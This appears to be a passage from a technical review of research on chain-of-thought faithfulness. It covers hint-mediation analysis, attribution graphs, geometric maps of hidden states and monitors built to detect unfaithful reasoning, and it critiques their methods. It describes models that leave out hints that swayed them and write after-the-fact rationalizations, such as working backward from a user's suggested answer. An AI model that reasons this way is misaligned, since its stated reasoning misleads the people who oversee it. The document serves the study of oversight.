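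|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 0.35 |
| Without the hint | Written after seeing the hint | 0.40 |
| With the hint | Written after seeing the hint | 0.80 |

If $x$ and $x_h$ are the questions without and with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ are the texts the model wrote for them, and $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the natural direct and indirect effects are

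$$\mathrm{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[p(x_h, c) - p(x, c)], \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)].$$

Here the direct effect is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. They add up to 0.55, less than the total effect of 0.70, because the hint and the new text reinforce each other.

Zaman and Srivastava calculated the direct and indirect effects for texts that didn't mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama-3-8B on two sets, and smaller for Gemma on two. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata tag, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. The researchers' explanation is that the tag gives the model an answer, which the model then rationalizes in the text, while the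 squares are subtler and influence the answer through the reasoning.

This is evidence that some such texts play a part in reaching the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* likewise argues that they are often not purely after-the-fact rationalizations. The paper suggests that models omit hints because most statements in a chain of thought serve a purpose, and mentioning the hint may not.

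But all the sample texts in Zaman and Srivastava's paper end by stating the chosen answer. If those endings stayed in place during the swap, the indirect effect could come from the model copying the answer and ignoring the argument. Cutting each text off before it first states an answer and measuring the indirect effect again would show how much the argument itself contributes.

For Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect with the metadata tag was negative on both sets of questions tested, meaning that the text the model wrote after seeing the tag made the hinted answer less likely, on average, than its original text did. The researchers suggest that reasoning may suppress the influence of such hints. Another possibility is that the text sometimes argued for a different option while the tag changed the final answer directly. The averages are consistent with both explanations. If the second is right,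 the text would be worse than incomplete in those cases, because it would lead a reader to expect a different answer from the one the model gave.

### Tracing an answer back to the hint

Mediation analysis treats everything inside the model as a single step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down, and told it they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine is about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4.

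The researchers then built an attribution graph, which approximates the model with interpretable features and estimates how much each active feature contributes to the others on that prompt. In the graph, the 0.8 traced back to the 4 in the user's message and to the upcoming multiplication by 5. The model had divided the suggested answer by 5 and presented the result as the cosine, so its text gives the steps in the reverse of the order it computed them.

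A lens applied just before the model wrote "0.8" might well have shown both 0.8 and 4, but it could have shown the same two numbers if the model had calculated the cosine and was comparing its result with the user's. The graph also shows where each number came from and what it led to, and researchers can test a proposed route by suppressing a feature on it. This comes much closer to what we need to judge faithfulness, but it takes far more work, and each graph covers a single prompt. The graph describes an approximation of the model and doesn't explain why the model attends to the tokens it does. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

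## Low-dimensional maps of the reasoning process

A geometric map can cover thousands of traces at once, which an attribution graph cannot, but it reveals much less about any single state. To make one, researchers record a hidden state at each token or step of a chain of thought, treat the states as points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and join them in order to form a path. They then project the path to two or three dimensions for a plot or summarize it with a few statistics.

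If faithful and unfaithful traces followed differently shaped paths, researchers could tell them apart without knowing which words to look for in a lens. Several papers from 2026 report shapes that vary with the subject, the correctness of the answer or the faithfulness of the text, but most of these shapes could have other causes.

### From a trace to a picture

The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA). Given $N$ hidden states $h_i$ with mean $\bar h$, it finds the directions $u_k$ along which they vary most:

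$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(h_i-\bar h)^\top, \qquad C u_k = \lambda_k u_k, \qquad y_{i,k} = u_k^\top (h_i - \bar h).$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along $u_k$. A two-dimensional plot shows $y_{i,1}$ against $y_{i,2}$, the coordinates along the two directions with the largest eigenvalues. The explained variance of the first $k$ components is their share of the total variance, $(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k)/\sum_j \lambda_j$.

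Two other methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are non-linear. They arrange the points so that close neighbors in the original space stay close. This is good for spotting clusters, but the distance between clusters and a cluster's position in the plot mean little.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which one can move locally without leaving the data. A coiled thread has an intrinsic dimension of one, though PCA needs three components to describe it. One estimator, TwoNN, compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbor, $r_{i,1}$, with the distance to its second nearest, $r_{i,2}$:

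$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log (r_{i,2}/r_{i,1})}.$$

In higher dimensions, there is more room just beyond the nearest neighbor, so the distances to the first and second neighbors are more alike. If the second neighbor is typically 5 per cent farther away than the first, the estimated dimension is about 20.

### Variance is not function

Suppose a hidden state has two uncorrelated coordinates. The first records the model's position in the text and has a variance of 100. The second is +1 if the model is going to answer yes and −1 if it is going to answer no, and has a variance of 1. The first principal component is then the position coordinate, which explains about 99 per cent of the variance, and a plot of it shows nothing about the answer. The model can still use the second coordinate to produce its answer.

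The result also depends on the coordinates' units. If we divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before running PCA, the two have equal variance. Belrose and colleagues found that a few dimensions of a real model's hidden state have very large variance, so PCA on the raw states will mostly plot those. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance, yet edits to it changed the model's answers.

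In *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026) study small trained models that solve mazes and Sudoku puzzles by applying the same block of layers to a latent state hundreds of times. One figure projects the path of a maze solver's state, which contains more than 100,000 numbers, onto two principal components. The path repeatedly follows a loop while the model's solution alternates between right and wrong. Pale regions mark where the solutions are right and wrong, but the researchers call these regions approximate and separately report the predictions from the actual states. This caution is justified because many different states project to the same point, and the model may solve the maze from some of them and fail from others.

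In the main experiment by Inui and colleagues, the state was still moving after 512 updates in about 15 per cent of mazes. In 83 per cent of those, the predicted solution changed at least once during the last 64 updates. They then retrained only the final part of the network, which turns a state into a solution, and averaged its outputs along the path. The paths stayed the same, but the solution now changed in only 24.5 per cent of these cases. A map of the paths therefore could not show which of the two systems had settled on an answer.

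### Shapes that come from noise

Imagine a path with no purpose at all, in which each state is the previous one plus an independent random step in a space with very many dimensions. If we fit PCA to a single long walk of $T$ steps, the components come out as

$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j} \approx \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}, \qquad y_k(t) \propto \frac{1}{k}\cos\frac{\pi k t}{T}.$$

The first component explains 61 per cent of the variance, the second 15 and the third 7, so three components out of thousands explain 83 per cent. Plotting the first two against each other gives a smooth arch, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$ is a parabola in $\cos\theta$. Because a cosine flattens at the ends, the path seems to start slowly, pass through a turning point and slow to a stop. A reader could easily take this for a model exploring a problem, having an insight and converging on an answer.

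Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved in 2018 that such walks produce these curves and concentrate their variance in this way. They also found that the walks looked much like the paths that neural network weights follow during training.

Pooling many traces reduces the problem because independent walks go in different directions, and a few components cannot capture them all. But pooling does not remove drift that the traces share. If every trace begins by restating the question and ends by giving an answer, the leading components will probably reflect position in the trace.

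Hidden states from successive tokens often behave quite differently from a random walk. Near the last layer, they largely reflect the next token, which may have little to do with the one before it. Researchers sometimes measure the smoothness of a path by the cosine between successive steps, $v_t = h_{t+1} - h_t$ and $v_{t+1} = h_{t+2} - h_{t+1}$. This cosine averages about zero for a random walk and about −0.5 for unrelated states, so a path through unrelated states appears to zigzag. The average is negative because $h_{t+1}$ appears in both steps with opposite signs. If a centered state has an average squared length of $\sigma^2$, the dot product of the two steps averages $-\sigma^2$ and each step has an average squared length of $2\sigma^2$, which gives a ratio of −0.5.

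### Reasoning about law, science, code and mathematics

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) measured more than 25,000 chains of thought in four subject areas from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, treating each chain as a path of final-layer hidden states. The measurements include the number of principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance and the alignment of the paths, which is the average cosine between each path's overall displacement, $h_T - h_0$, and the mean displacement.

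In law, the number of components fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one, and alignment rose from 0.72 to 0.94. In science, the number of components hardly changed (237 and 235), and in mathematics it was 501 for both models. In code, the paths formed clearer clusters in the larger model. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, rose from 0.13 to 0.42. Anderson describes these patterns as phases, with legal reasoning "crystallizing" as models grow while science and mathematics stay "liquid".

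That interpretation seems premature. Three of the six component counts are exactly 501, across different subjects and models, which suggests a ceiling in the analysis. If so, the constant figure for mathematics is uninformative, and the drop in law could be larger than reported. The paper also reports that in law the ratio of global to local dimension fell from about ten to about one. But it puts the intrinsic dimension at 20 to 25 everywhere, and 274 divided by 25 is about 11, not one, so either the ratio uses another measure of global dimension or the numbers are inconsistent. The two models also come from different Llama releases (3 and 3.1), so they differ in more than size.

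Alignment may largely measure format. If the larger model opened every legal analysis with the same phrase and closed with the same kind of verdict, the first and last hidden states would be similar from case to case. The displacements would then line up regardless of how the model reached its verdicts. More uniform text would also tend to need fewer components.

Anderson also finds that the cosine between successive moves is about −0.4 in every subject and both models, and calls this a universal oscillation that may come from attention and feedforward layers working against each other. Unrelated states would give −0.5, and successive states with a correlation of 0.2 that fades geometrically would give −0.4. The simpler explanation is that neighboring tokens have only a little in common, whatever the subject. Shuffling each trace and measuring again would show how much of the −0.4 depends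 on token order.

One experiment in the paper is relevant to faithfulness, although the paper sets that question aside. Anderson trained a network to predict the last hidden state of a legal trace from the first state and the first move. A second trained network then recovered the answer from the predicted state in 63.6 per cent of held-out tasks, ten percentage points above the baselines. This result may not be further evidence that answers form early, because a trained predictor, like the tuned lens, can predict an answer that the model has not yet computed.

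### A map of faithful and unfaithful traces

*GeoFaith* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim, reporting that faithful and unfaithful reasoning occupy different regions of the hidden-state space. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 128 principal components, about 3 per cent of the dimensions, explained most of the variance, and TwoNN estimates of intrinsic dimension were low at every layer. In UMAP plots for mathematics, logic, knowledge and tool use, the faithful states form a central core and the unfaithful ones lie around it.

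The researchers obtained the two classes from RFEval, a benchmark of 7,186 problems, each paired with a subtly flawed argument. One part of the appendix describes a behavioral label, under which a trace counts as faithful if the model's reasoning agrees with its answer and the model responds appropriately to the flawed argument. But in the account of how the researchers extracted the hidden states, the classes differ by input. The model reads only the problem in the faithful condition, and also reads a hint or a hallucinated response in the unfaithful condition. The researchers took the hidden state at the last token in both cases.

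On that second account, the map reflects differences between prompts. A model that read the hint and ignored it would still end up in a different state from a model that never saw one. In the Jupiter example, such a map would separate questions that mention the professor from questions that don't, whether or not the professor influenced the answer.

The size of the separation makes this explanation more likely. Lv and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each state to 32 numbers with an estimate of uncertainty and then reconstructs it. In the compressed space they compared the shortest route between two states through the data with the straight line between them. The ratio was lower for unfaithful traces, which they interpret as a sign of shortcuts. They also measured a statistical distance that takes the uncertainty into account. The table gives the difference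 between the two classes in standard deviations (Cohen's d):

| Task | Route compared with straight line | Statistical distance |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 1.11 | 1.48 |
| Hallucination | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| Logic puzzles (ProntoQA) | 2.48 | 5.44 |
| Mathematics | 2.63 | 4.18 |

Two bell curves 5.44 standard deviations apart overlap by less than 1 per cent. Researchers have trouble agreeing whether a single text acknowledges a hint, so a gap that wide suggests that the two classes differ in something as simple as extra text in the prompt. A fairer test would put the same hint in every prompt and compare runs in which the model ignored it, followed it openly and followed it silently. If the silent runs still occupied a separate region, the map would reflect faithfulness.

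### Who decides that a step is unfaithful

Lv and colleagues also train a detector that labels individual steps, but this work has a different problem. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 annotated about 1,000 solutions. The researchers kept the 78.5 per cent on which all three agreed and had people review the result. The consensus closely matched human experts (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

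But the annotators saw only text. Under the guidelines, they had to check whether a step follows from the earlier ones, whether its calculations and facts are right, and whether it seems to justify an answer chosen in advance. A faithful step has to follow "without unexplained jumps or errors", so a mistaken step can hardly count as faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg warned, people cannot judge faithfulness by reading. Near-perfect agreement among the annotators therefore shows only that they share a view of what good reasoning looks like.

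In one of the paper's examples of unfaithful reasoning, the model is asked for the remainder of a product of 13 terms. Its response cites "symmetry and properties of roots of unity", states that the product is 13² = 169, and gives that as the answer. The paper calls this an illogical shortcut. The argument is mathematically invalid, but it may be quite an accurate report of what happened inside the model, which may have had nothing to go on except a vague association between symmetry and 13². In another example, the paper faults a step for describing a chemical reaction as the wrong type. The description is factually wrong, but it may well reflect how the model had classified the reaction.

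The labels fit the strict definition used by Barez and colleagues, which requires a faithful step to be sound. Under the definition this field mostly uses, the labels measure plausibility and correctness, and also capture some real cases of rationalization. Lv and colleagues acknowledge the gap in their limitations, where they say that replacing each step and measuring the effect would be more direct, but that the computation required grows with the square of the number of steps. The evidence for the final scores is also unfinished in places. For example, the numbers in a table comparing three faithfulness judges are placeholders, according to its caption.

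The paper's findings about timing rely on the same labels. At each step, the researchers computed the entropy of the model's predictions for the final answer, which is high when probability is spread across many answers. Entropy stayed flat, jumped or kept reversing direction at 79.3 per cent of unfaithful steps and 36.5 per cent of faithful ones. Flat, low entropy could mean that the model's answer was already settled. But a model that is making errors might also produce jumps and reversals, and the annotators would have marked those errors as unfaithful.

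### How far the hidden states move

Instead of drawing a map, Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, reduce each path to one number. They measure how far the state at each layer moves from one token to the next, and average the result with more weight on the layers that change the state most:

$$\mathrm{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W_{t,\ell}\,\lVert h_{\ell,t}-h_{\ell,t-1}\rVert, \qquad W_{t,\ell} = \frac{\exp\lVert h_{\ell,t}-h_{\ell-1,t}\rVert}{\sum_{k}\exp\lVert h_{k,t}-h_{k-1,t}\rVert}.$$

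Because the weights are exponential, a layer that changes the state by 15 units gets 148 times the weight of one that changes it by 10. The score may therefore come mostly from one or two layers.

In reasoning models, the states moved more when the answer was right, especially in mathematics and science. The researchers measured how well this movement predicted a right answer using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, movement scored 0.78, 0.69 and 0.74 for the three larger Qwen3 models tested, while preferring shorter outputs scored 0.78, 0.71 and 0.70. For gpt-oss-20b on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, output length predicted right answers much better than movement did (0.77 against 0.60).

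Movement might therefore be an indirect measure of length. Furuya and Tanimura checked this by comparing only answers of similar length, and movement still predicted correctness. This is the right control, but they report it only for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500.

They also varied how much reasoning the model had to do itself by putting part or all of a worked solution in the prompt. Average movement fell when the prompt contained half of the solution, but returned almost to its original level when it contained the full solution. Within both right and wrong answers, however, movement fell as the prompt contained more of the solution. The overall average rose again only because the model got more answers right, and right answers have higher movement.

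The researchers conclude that the model does less internal reasoning when someone else supplies the steps. That is plausible, but the model also writes different text when given the steps, and the distance between neighboring states depends partly on the words. Running the model on identical text under each prompt would separate the two explanations.

Even a perfect measure of internal effort would not show whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. Hidden states can move a great deal while a model writes an honest derivation, and just as much while it works out how to defend the professor's answer.

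### Models that reason in vectors

Coconut and CODI provide no written steps to compare with the path, but they show what PCA picks up when the sequence is short and regular. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) plots six vectors per problem for GPT-2 small versions of both methods, using 8,792 problems from GSM8K.

In Coconut, the second principal component separated early vectors from late ones, with the middle two in between. In CODI, the first component separated early from late. The average paths for right and wrong answers nearly overlapped in Coconut, and the researchers say linear PCA can't separate them. With t-SNE, the signal was weak in both models.

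This is the two-coordinate example in real data. The vectors differ most by their position in the sequence, and any difference between right and wrong answers is too small to show up. The vectors can still contain information about the solution. Liang and Pan read intermediate values from CODI vectors with the logit lens, and a classifier trained on right and wrong answers might find a direction that PCA misses, since PCA doesn't use those labels.

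Other conclusions in the paper go beyond what its plots support. In another projection, Coconut's points start close together and spread out by the sixth vector. Each point belongs to a different problem, so the spread shows that the problems become easier to tell apart as the model works on them, as expected from any method that computes thousands of different answers. Duraipandian and colleagues instead interpret the spread as the model exploring several lines of reasoning at once. Showing that a single run keeps several options open would require reading several candidate answers from one state.

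The standard CODI model's moves also tend to reverse direction, with a mostly negative cosine between consecutive moves. As with the Llama paths, unrelated points would give a cosine of −0.5. The paper's discussion says that CODI reaches right answers by shorter paths, but its appendix reports slightly longer paths for right answers in both models. Both models were trained on GSM8K, and the plots combine its training and test problems, so the plots don't show whether the patterns hold on unfamiliar problems.

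### What a claim about paths needs

These studies suggest a list of controls that anyone could run before interpreting the shape of a path:

| Control | What it guards against | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled steps or a random walk | Shapes that any sequence of points would produce | Neither Lv and colleagues nor Duraipandian and colleagues report one |
| Traces of equal length | Harder problems leading to longer traces | Furuya and Tanimura, for one model on one benchmark |
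| One subject at a time | Differences in vocabulary and format | Anderson; Lv and colleagues; Duraipandian and colleagues |
| Right and wrong answers kept apart | A map of correctness that looks like a map of faithfulness | Furuya and Tanimura; Duraipandian and colleagues |
| Held-out traces | Fitting the measure to the sample | Anderson, for predicted endpoints; Lv and colleagues, for the gaps between classes |

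Held-out traces from the same task provide a fairly weak test of a map. A region that marks unfaithful reasoning in general should still do so when researchers fit the map on mathematics and apply it to legal questions.

A better design starts from a task in which the path has a known meaning. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with four buttons. One shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent, and after 2 to 15 rounds the player must name the biased one. Bayes' rule gives the probability the player should assign to each button after every round. If the player presses A three times and sees red, red and green, the probability that A is the biased button should rise from 25 per cent to 38, then to 52, and then fall to 18.

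The researchers fitted a behavioral model that starts from these ideal beliefs and allows for faults such as forgetting early evidence. This model predicts a path of beliefs for each player, and the hidden states of gpt-oss-20b followed the predicted path from round to round. The projected curve can therefore be checked against a separate prediction, and a smooth arch alone would not be enough to show a match.

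Guiomar and colleagues describe the match as a correlate, so the beliefs can be decoded, but the model may not use them. An experimenter could test whether it does by pushing the state from the region for A toward the region for B and checking whether the model's choice changes. The same task could also test faithfulness directly, because the model writes out its reasoning between rounds. If the model wrote that the evidence favored B while its hidden states were still in the region for A, and pushing those states changed its choice, the researchers would have found a specific false statement in the reasoning.

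## Detectors of unfaithful reasoning tested against labels

Researchers can train a classifier to distinguish faithful chains of thought from unfaithful ones instead of interpreting the shape of a path. They collect labelled chains of thought, compute numerical features from the projected hidden states of each one, train the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. If it does well on the chains it wasn't trained on, the features contain information about the labels.

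Raw accuracy is a poor measure of success when one class is much larger. In one dataset below, 87.5 per cent of the traces are unfaithful, so a program that always answers "unfaithful" is right 87.5 per cent of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two classes:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{faithful traces called faithful}}{\text{all faithful traces}} + \frac{\text{unfaithful traces called unfaithful}}{\text{all unfaithful traces}}\right).$$

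A program that always answers "unfaithful" scores 0.5. AUROC here is the probability that a random faithful trace scores higher than a random unfaithful one. For both measures, 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

### How two benchmarks label a trace

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 1,000 traces from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions cover logic (LogiQA), algebra word problems (AQuA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and biomedicine (HLE-Bio). Two experts separately labelled each trace, discussed cases where they disagreed or were unsure, and then checked each other's labels. They discarded any case they couldn't settle. Their final agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97, but we can infer little from it about how often two readers would agree without discussion.

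The annotators looked for signs that the model had built its argument around an answer it already had, or that its steps didn't connect. The most common sign was a skipped step. Under the guidelines, a trace with mistakes can still count as faithful, which is an improvement on the labels behind the GeoFaith map in the previous section. But these annotators also saw only text. Shen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the internal reasoning directly, and use visible signs instead.

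One example shows that annotators' labels can be a loose substitute for evidence of how a model chose its answer. Asked what "coma" originally stood for, a model traces the word to a Greek term for deep sleep and correctly concludes that it didn't stand for anything. The annotators marked this unfaithful for "overturning previous reasoning without giving any explanation". It is hard to see which earlier claim the model overturned, and the text doesn't show how the model actually chose its answer.

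Part of BonaFide, a 2026 benchmark by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, uses hints that point to a wrong answer and keeps only traces that end in that answer. A trace counts as faithful if the model acknowledges relying on the hint, and unfaithful if the model leaves this out or credits an invented source. This gives better evidence about what caused the answer, since few models would reach the hinted wrong answer by accident, but the faithfulness label still depends on what the trace mentions.

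### How VERITAS builds its features

The most developed detector based on the J-lens is VERITAS, which Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tested on both benchmarks in October 2026. It works as follows:

1. Feed the question and the finished trace to a language model in one pass. Record the hidden states at the ends of sentences and clauses.
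2. Divide the trace into five equal phases and average the states within each phase at each layer. Every trace, long or short, becomes a grid of layers by phases.
3. On a separate set of questions, pair a faithful trace with an unfaithful trace for the same question. In each cell of the grid, average the difference between the two.
4. Compare that difference with the J-lens directions of 2,048 candidate words and keep the few that match best. These are the anchor words.
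5. Measure how closely a new trace's states align with the anchor words, summarize the result in three sets of features, and train a logistic regression on them.

In symbols, the score of word $w$ at layer $\ell$ and phase $p$ is

$$s_{\ell,p,w} = \cos\left(v_{\ell,w},\; \mathbb{E}_q\left[\bar h^{\,\text{faithful}}_{q,\ell,p} - \bar h^{\,\text{unfaithful}}_{q,\ell,p}\right]\right),$$

where $v_{\ell,w}$ is the word's J-lens direction and $\bar h$ is an averaged hidden state for question $q$. A high score means that faithful traces lean toward the word more than unfaithful ones do.

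The first set of features, called Map, holds one number per cell, the average alignment with that cell's anchor words, weighted by their scores. If a cell's anchors are "text" (score 0.3) and "assess" (0.1), and a new trace aligns with them at 0.2 and 0.04, the entry is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.16. Profile holds one number per word, averaged over the cells that selected it. Dynamics measures whether alignment keeps changing in the same direction from cell to cell. If $r_{\ell,p}$ lists the alignments with all the anchor words, its entry along the depth of the model is

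$$c_{\ell,p} = \cos\left(r_{\ell,p} - r_{\ell-1,p},\; r_{\ell-1,p} - r_{\ell-2,p}\right),$$

and there is a matching entry along the phases. Together they make 554 features for Qwen3-4B and 445 for Llama 3.1 8B, the two models that Wang and colleagues used to read the traces.

### How well it does

The researchers tested with five-fold cross-validation and kept all the traces for one question in the same fold. The table gives balanced accuracy, with the best competing method chosen separately for each dataset:

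| Dataset | Faithful, unfaithful traces | VERITAS with Qwen3 | Best competitor | VERITAS with Llama 3.1 | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 127, 889 | 0.852 | 0.819 | 0.884 | 0.789 |
| AQuA | 273, 81 | 0.765 | 0.730 | 0.720 | 0.677 |
| LogiQA | 273, 127 | 0.719 | 0.709 | 0.688 | 0.622 |
| TruthfulQA | 280, 109 | 0.768 | 0.726 | 0.773 | 0.709 |
| HLE-Bio | 96, 65 | 0.641 | 0.552 | 0.621 | 0.558 |

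VERITAS averages 0.749 with Qwen3 and 0.737 with Llama. The strongest single competitor with Qwen3 is answer tracing, which uses the model's token probabilities and averages 0.655. With Llama, it is a plain probe on the hidden state of the last token, which averages 0.644. The results are weakest on HLE-Bio, which has only 161 traces, fewer than the number of features in either version of VERITAS. Sampling error alone is about 0.04 there.

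Suppose a monitor with a score of 0.75 correctly classifies three-quarters of faithful traces and three-quarters of unfaithful ones. If it is run on 1,000 traces, of which 50 are unfaithful, it would catch about 38 of the unfaithful traces and wrongly flag about 240 faithful ones.

Some of VERITAS's lead probably comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. Their main results use the VERITAS configuration with the highest balanced accuracy, whereas the plain probes used only one preset layer and did not adjust for unequal class sizes. In a separate analysis with Qwen3, the full method averages 0.695 on the four FaithCoT-Bench datasets, compared with 0.723 in the main results. This difference of 0.028 is close to VERITAS's lead over the best competitor on several datasets. On BonaFide with Qwen3, a plain probe has a higher AUROC than the full method (0.898 vs. 0.883).

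The language-model judges were also weak. Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B as judges, with written reasoning switched off, and the two models averaged 0.575 and 0.502. On BonaFide, the Llama judge scored 0.425, below chance, although its task was only to detect whether the text disclosed the hint's influence. A better judge might well have closed much of the gap. Shen and colleagues tested eleven methods on FaithCoT-Bench and found that judges generally did best, as one would expect when the labels come from people reading text.

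### Transfer to other datasets

A general detector of unfaithfulness should work on subjects it wasn't trained on. Wang and colleagues tested VERITAS this way by taking anchor words from one FaithCoT-Bench dataset and using them on another. VERITAS kept 97 to 99 per cent of its balanced accuracy when they retrained the classifier on the second dataset, and 88 to 90 per cent when they reused the classifier from the first.

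These percentages make the transfer look better than it is, because random guessing would score 0.5, which is about 70 per cent of 0.72. The fall from 0.72 to about 0.64 loses more than a third of the advantage over chance. All four datasets also share the same writers and annotators, so the test only measures transfer to new subjects. A harder test would be to train a detector on FaithCoT-Bench and test it on BonaFide, where the label means something different.

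Almost any set of words might match the anchor words' near-perfect transfer, because the classifier is freshly trained and more than a hundred word directions together describe the hidden state in some detail. Wang and colleagues don't report a control with randomly chosen words.

### Whose hidden states the detector reads

The hidden states in VERITAS mostly come from a model reading traces that another model wrote, although Wang and colleagues present VERITAS as showing how unfaithfulness develops while a model generates its reasoning. Their appendix calls Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B "replay models", which read existing traces. Qwen3-4B wrote none of the FaithCoT-Bench traces. Llama 3.1 8B wrote about a quarter of them, and Qwen2.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini wrote the rest. The traces in BonaFide came from ten models.

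If a model rereads its own trace after exactly the same prompt, the pass reproduces the hidden states it had while writing. A detector could then find something the model represented and left out. A different model computes its hidden states from the question and the text alone. If $R$ is the writer's internal computation, $q$ the question, $c$ the text and $h'$ the reader's hidden states, the information flows one way:

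$$R \to (q,c) \to h', \qquad\text{so}\qquad I(R;h') \le I(R;(q,c)),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reader's states can't reveal more about the writer than the text and question already do. Suppose one model wrote the Jupiter passage to justify the professor's answer, and another wrote the same words, after the same prompt, because it believed them. A third model reading the two passages would have identical hidden states, and VERITAS would give both the same score.

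On these traces, VERITAS is therefore mostly a text classifier that uses a language model to extract features. It can still be useful, because unfaithful reasoning may change the wording in ways that a language model can detect and a person would miss, and because this kind of detector works on models whose internals are inaccessible. But its results on these traces aren't evidence that the J-lens can show what the writer left unsaid.

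The results fit this interpretation. Qwen3 does slightly better than Llama on FaithCoT-Bench (0.723 against about 0.70), even though Llama is rereading some of its own traces and should have an advantage if access to the writer's own states helped. The models differ in other ways, so a cleaner check would score Llama separately on the traces it wrote.

### What the anchor words may be tracking

Anchor words make the detector easier to interpret than an ordinary probe. On BonaFide, "text", "provided", "statement", "clearly" and "assess" are among the words that contribute most to Profile, and faithful traces align with all five more strongly than unfaithful traces do. In the Map, faithful traces align most at layers 22 and 23 of Qwen3's 36 layers, and unfaithful ones near layer 17. Wang and colleagues conclude that faithful reasoning stays grounded in the question, while unfaithful reasoning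 shifts to explaining and reporting.

However, BonaFide defines a faithful trace as one in which the model admits using the hint. A model reading such a trace has just processed a sentence about material in the prompt, so we should expect its hidden states to lean toward "text" and "provided". The paper doesn't include the obvious comparison, a word-counting classifier trained on the same labels.

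Topic is less of a concern for the anchor words than which model wrote each trace, because both traces in a pair answer the same question. In FaithCoT-Bench, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini wrote the most traces that were both correct and faithful, while Llama and Qwen2.5 were unfaithful more often. A pair may therefore contrast Gemini's prose with Llama's, and a detector that recognized Llama's style would beat chance without measuring faithfulness. Leaving all of one model's traces out of training would prevent this, but keeping each question in one fold doesn't, because every model's traces appear in every fold.

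A detector could also score well by tracking whether the answer is correct instead of whether the reasoning is faithful. Shen and colleagues counted 605 correct and faithful traces, 185 correct and unfaithful, 189 wrong and faithful, and 204 wrong and unfaithful. A rule that called every correct answer faithful and every wrong one unfaithful would be right on 76 per cent of the faithful traces and 52 per cent of the unfaithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.64. VERITAS scores about the same on a new dataset, and many of its competitors score lower even without a change of dataset. The detector is never given the right answer, but a model's hidden states may well reflect errors in the solution it is reading, and the candidate words include "wrong", "error" and "correct". Testing on correct answers alone would show how much the detector relies on correctness. Correctness can't explain the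 results on BonaFide, where every answer is wrong.

Length may explain part of the BonaFide result. Wang and colleagues divided the traces into short, medium and long groups and tested each feature set within each group. They report scores from 0.688 to 0.753 within the groups, compared with 0.814 to 0.840 for the same feature sets on the undivided dataset. This drop would be expected if the detector had been using length to tell the classes apart, though the smaller size of the groups could also lower the scores.

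### Simpler methods and better labels

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues use a more careful design in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*. In one task, the prompt to Qwen3-32B includes a hint that attributes an answer to a Stanford professor, and the detector must tell whether the model deferred to the hint or would have given that answer anyway. They ran each question 50 times with the hint and 50 times without it and checked whether the hint shifted the answers, so the labels don't depend on anyone reading the text.

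The professor's hint is always correct in this task. In earlier versions that allowed wrong hints, a language model reading the trace reached an AUROC above 0.96, largely because it could check whether the answer was correct.

Ivanova and colleagues score detectors by multiplying the success rates on the two classes, so chance is 0.25. On questions like those in training, language models reading the text did best, at 0.77. Word counts scored 0.65, and probes on Qwen's own hidden states scored between 0.60 and 0.66. The best text reader lost its lead on questions about everyday physics, which none of the detectors had trained on. The version given no examples fell to 0.46 and word counts fell to 0.40, while an attention probe scored 0.67. This is some of the better evidence that a writer's hidden states contain information about a hint that the text doesn't readily show. But the result comes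 from only 20 questions, and the probe had no vocabulary readout, so we can't tell from it what that information is. In a related task on agreeing with the user, measuring how undecided the model was during its reasoning gave an AUROC of 0.83, so a probe may be detecting uncertainty.

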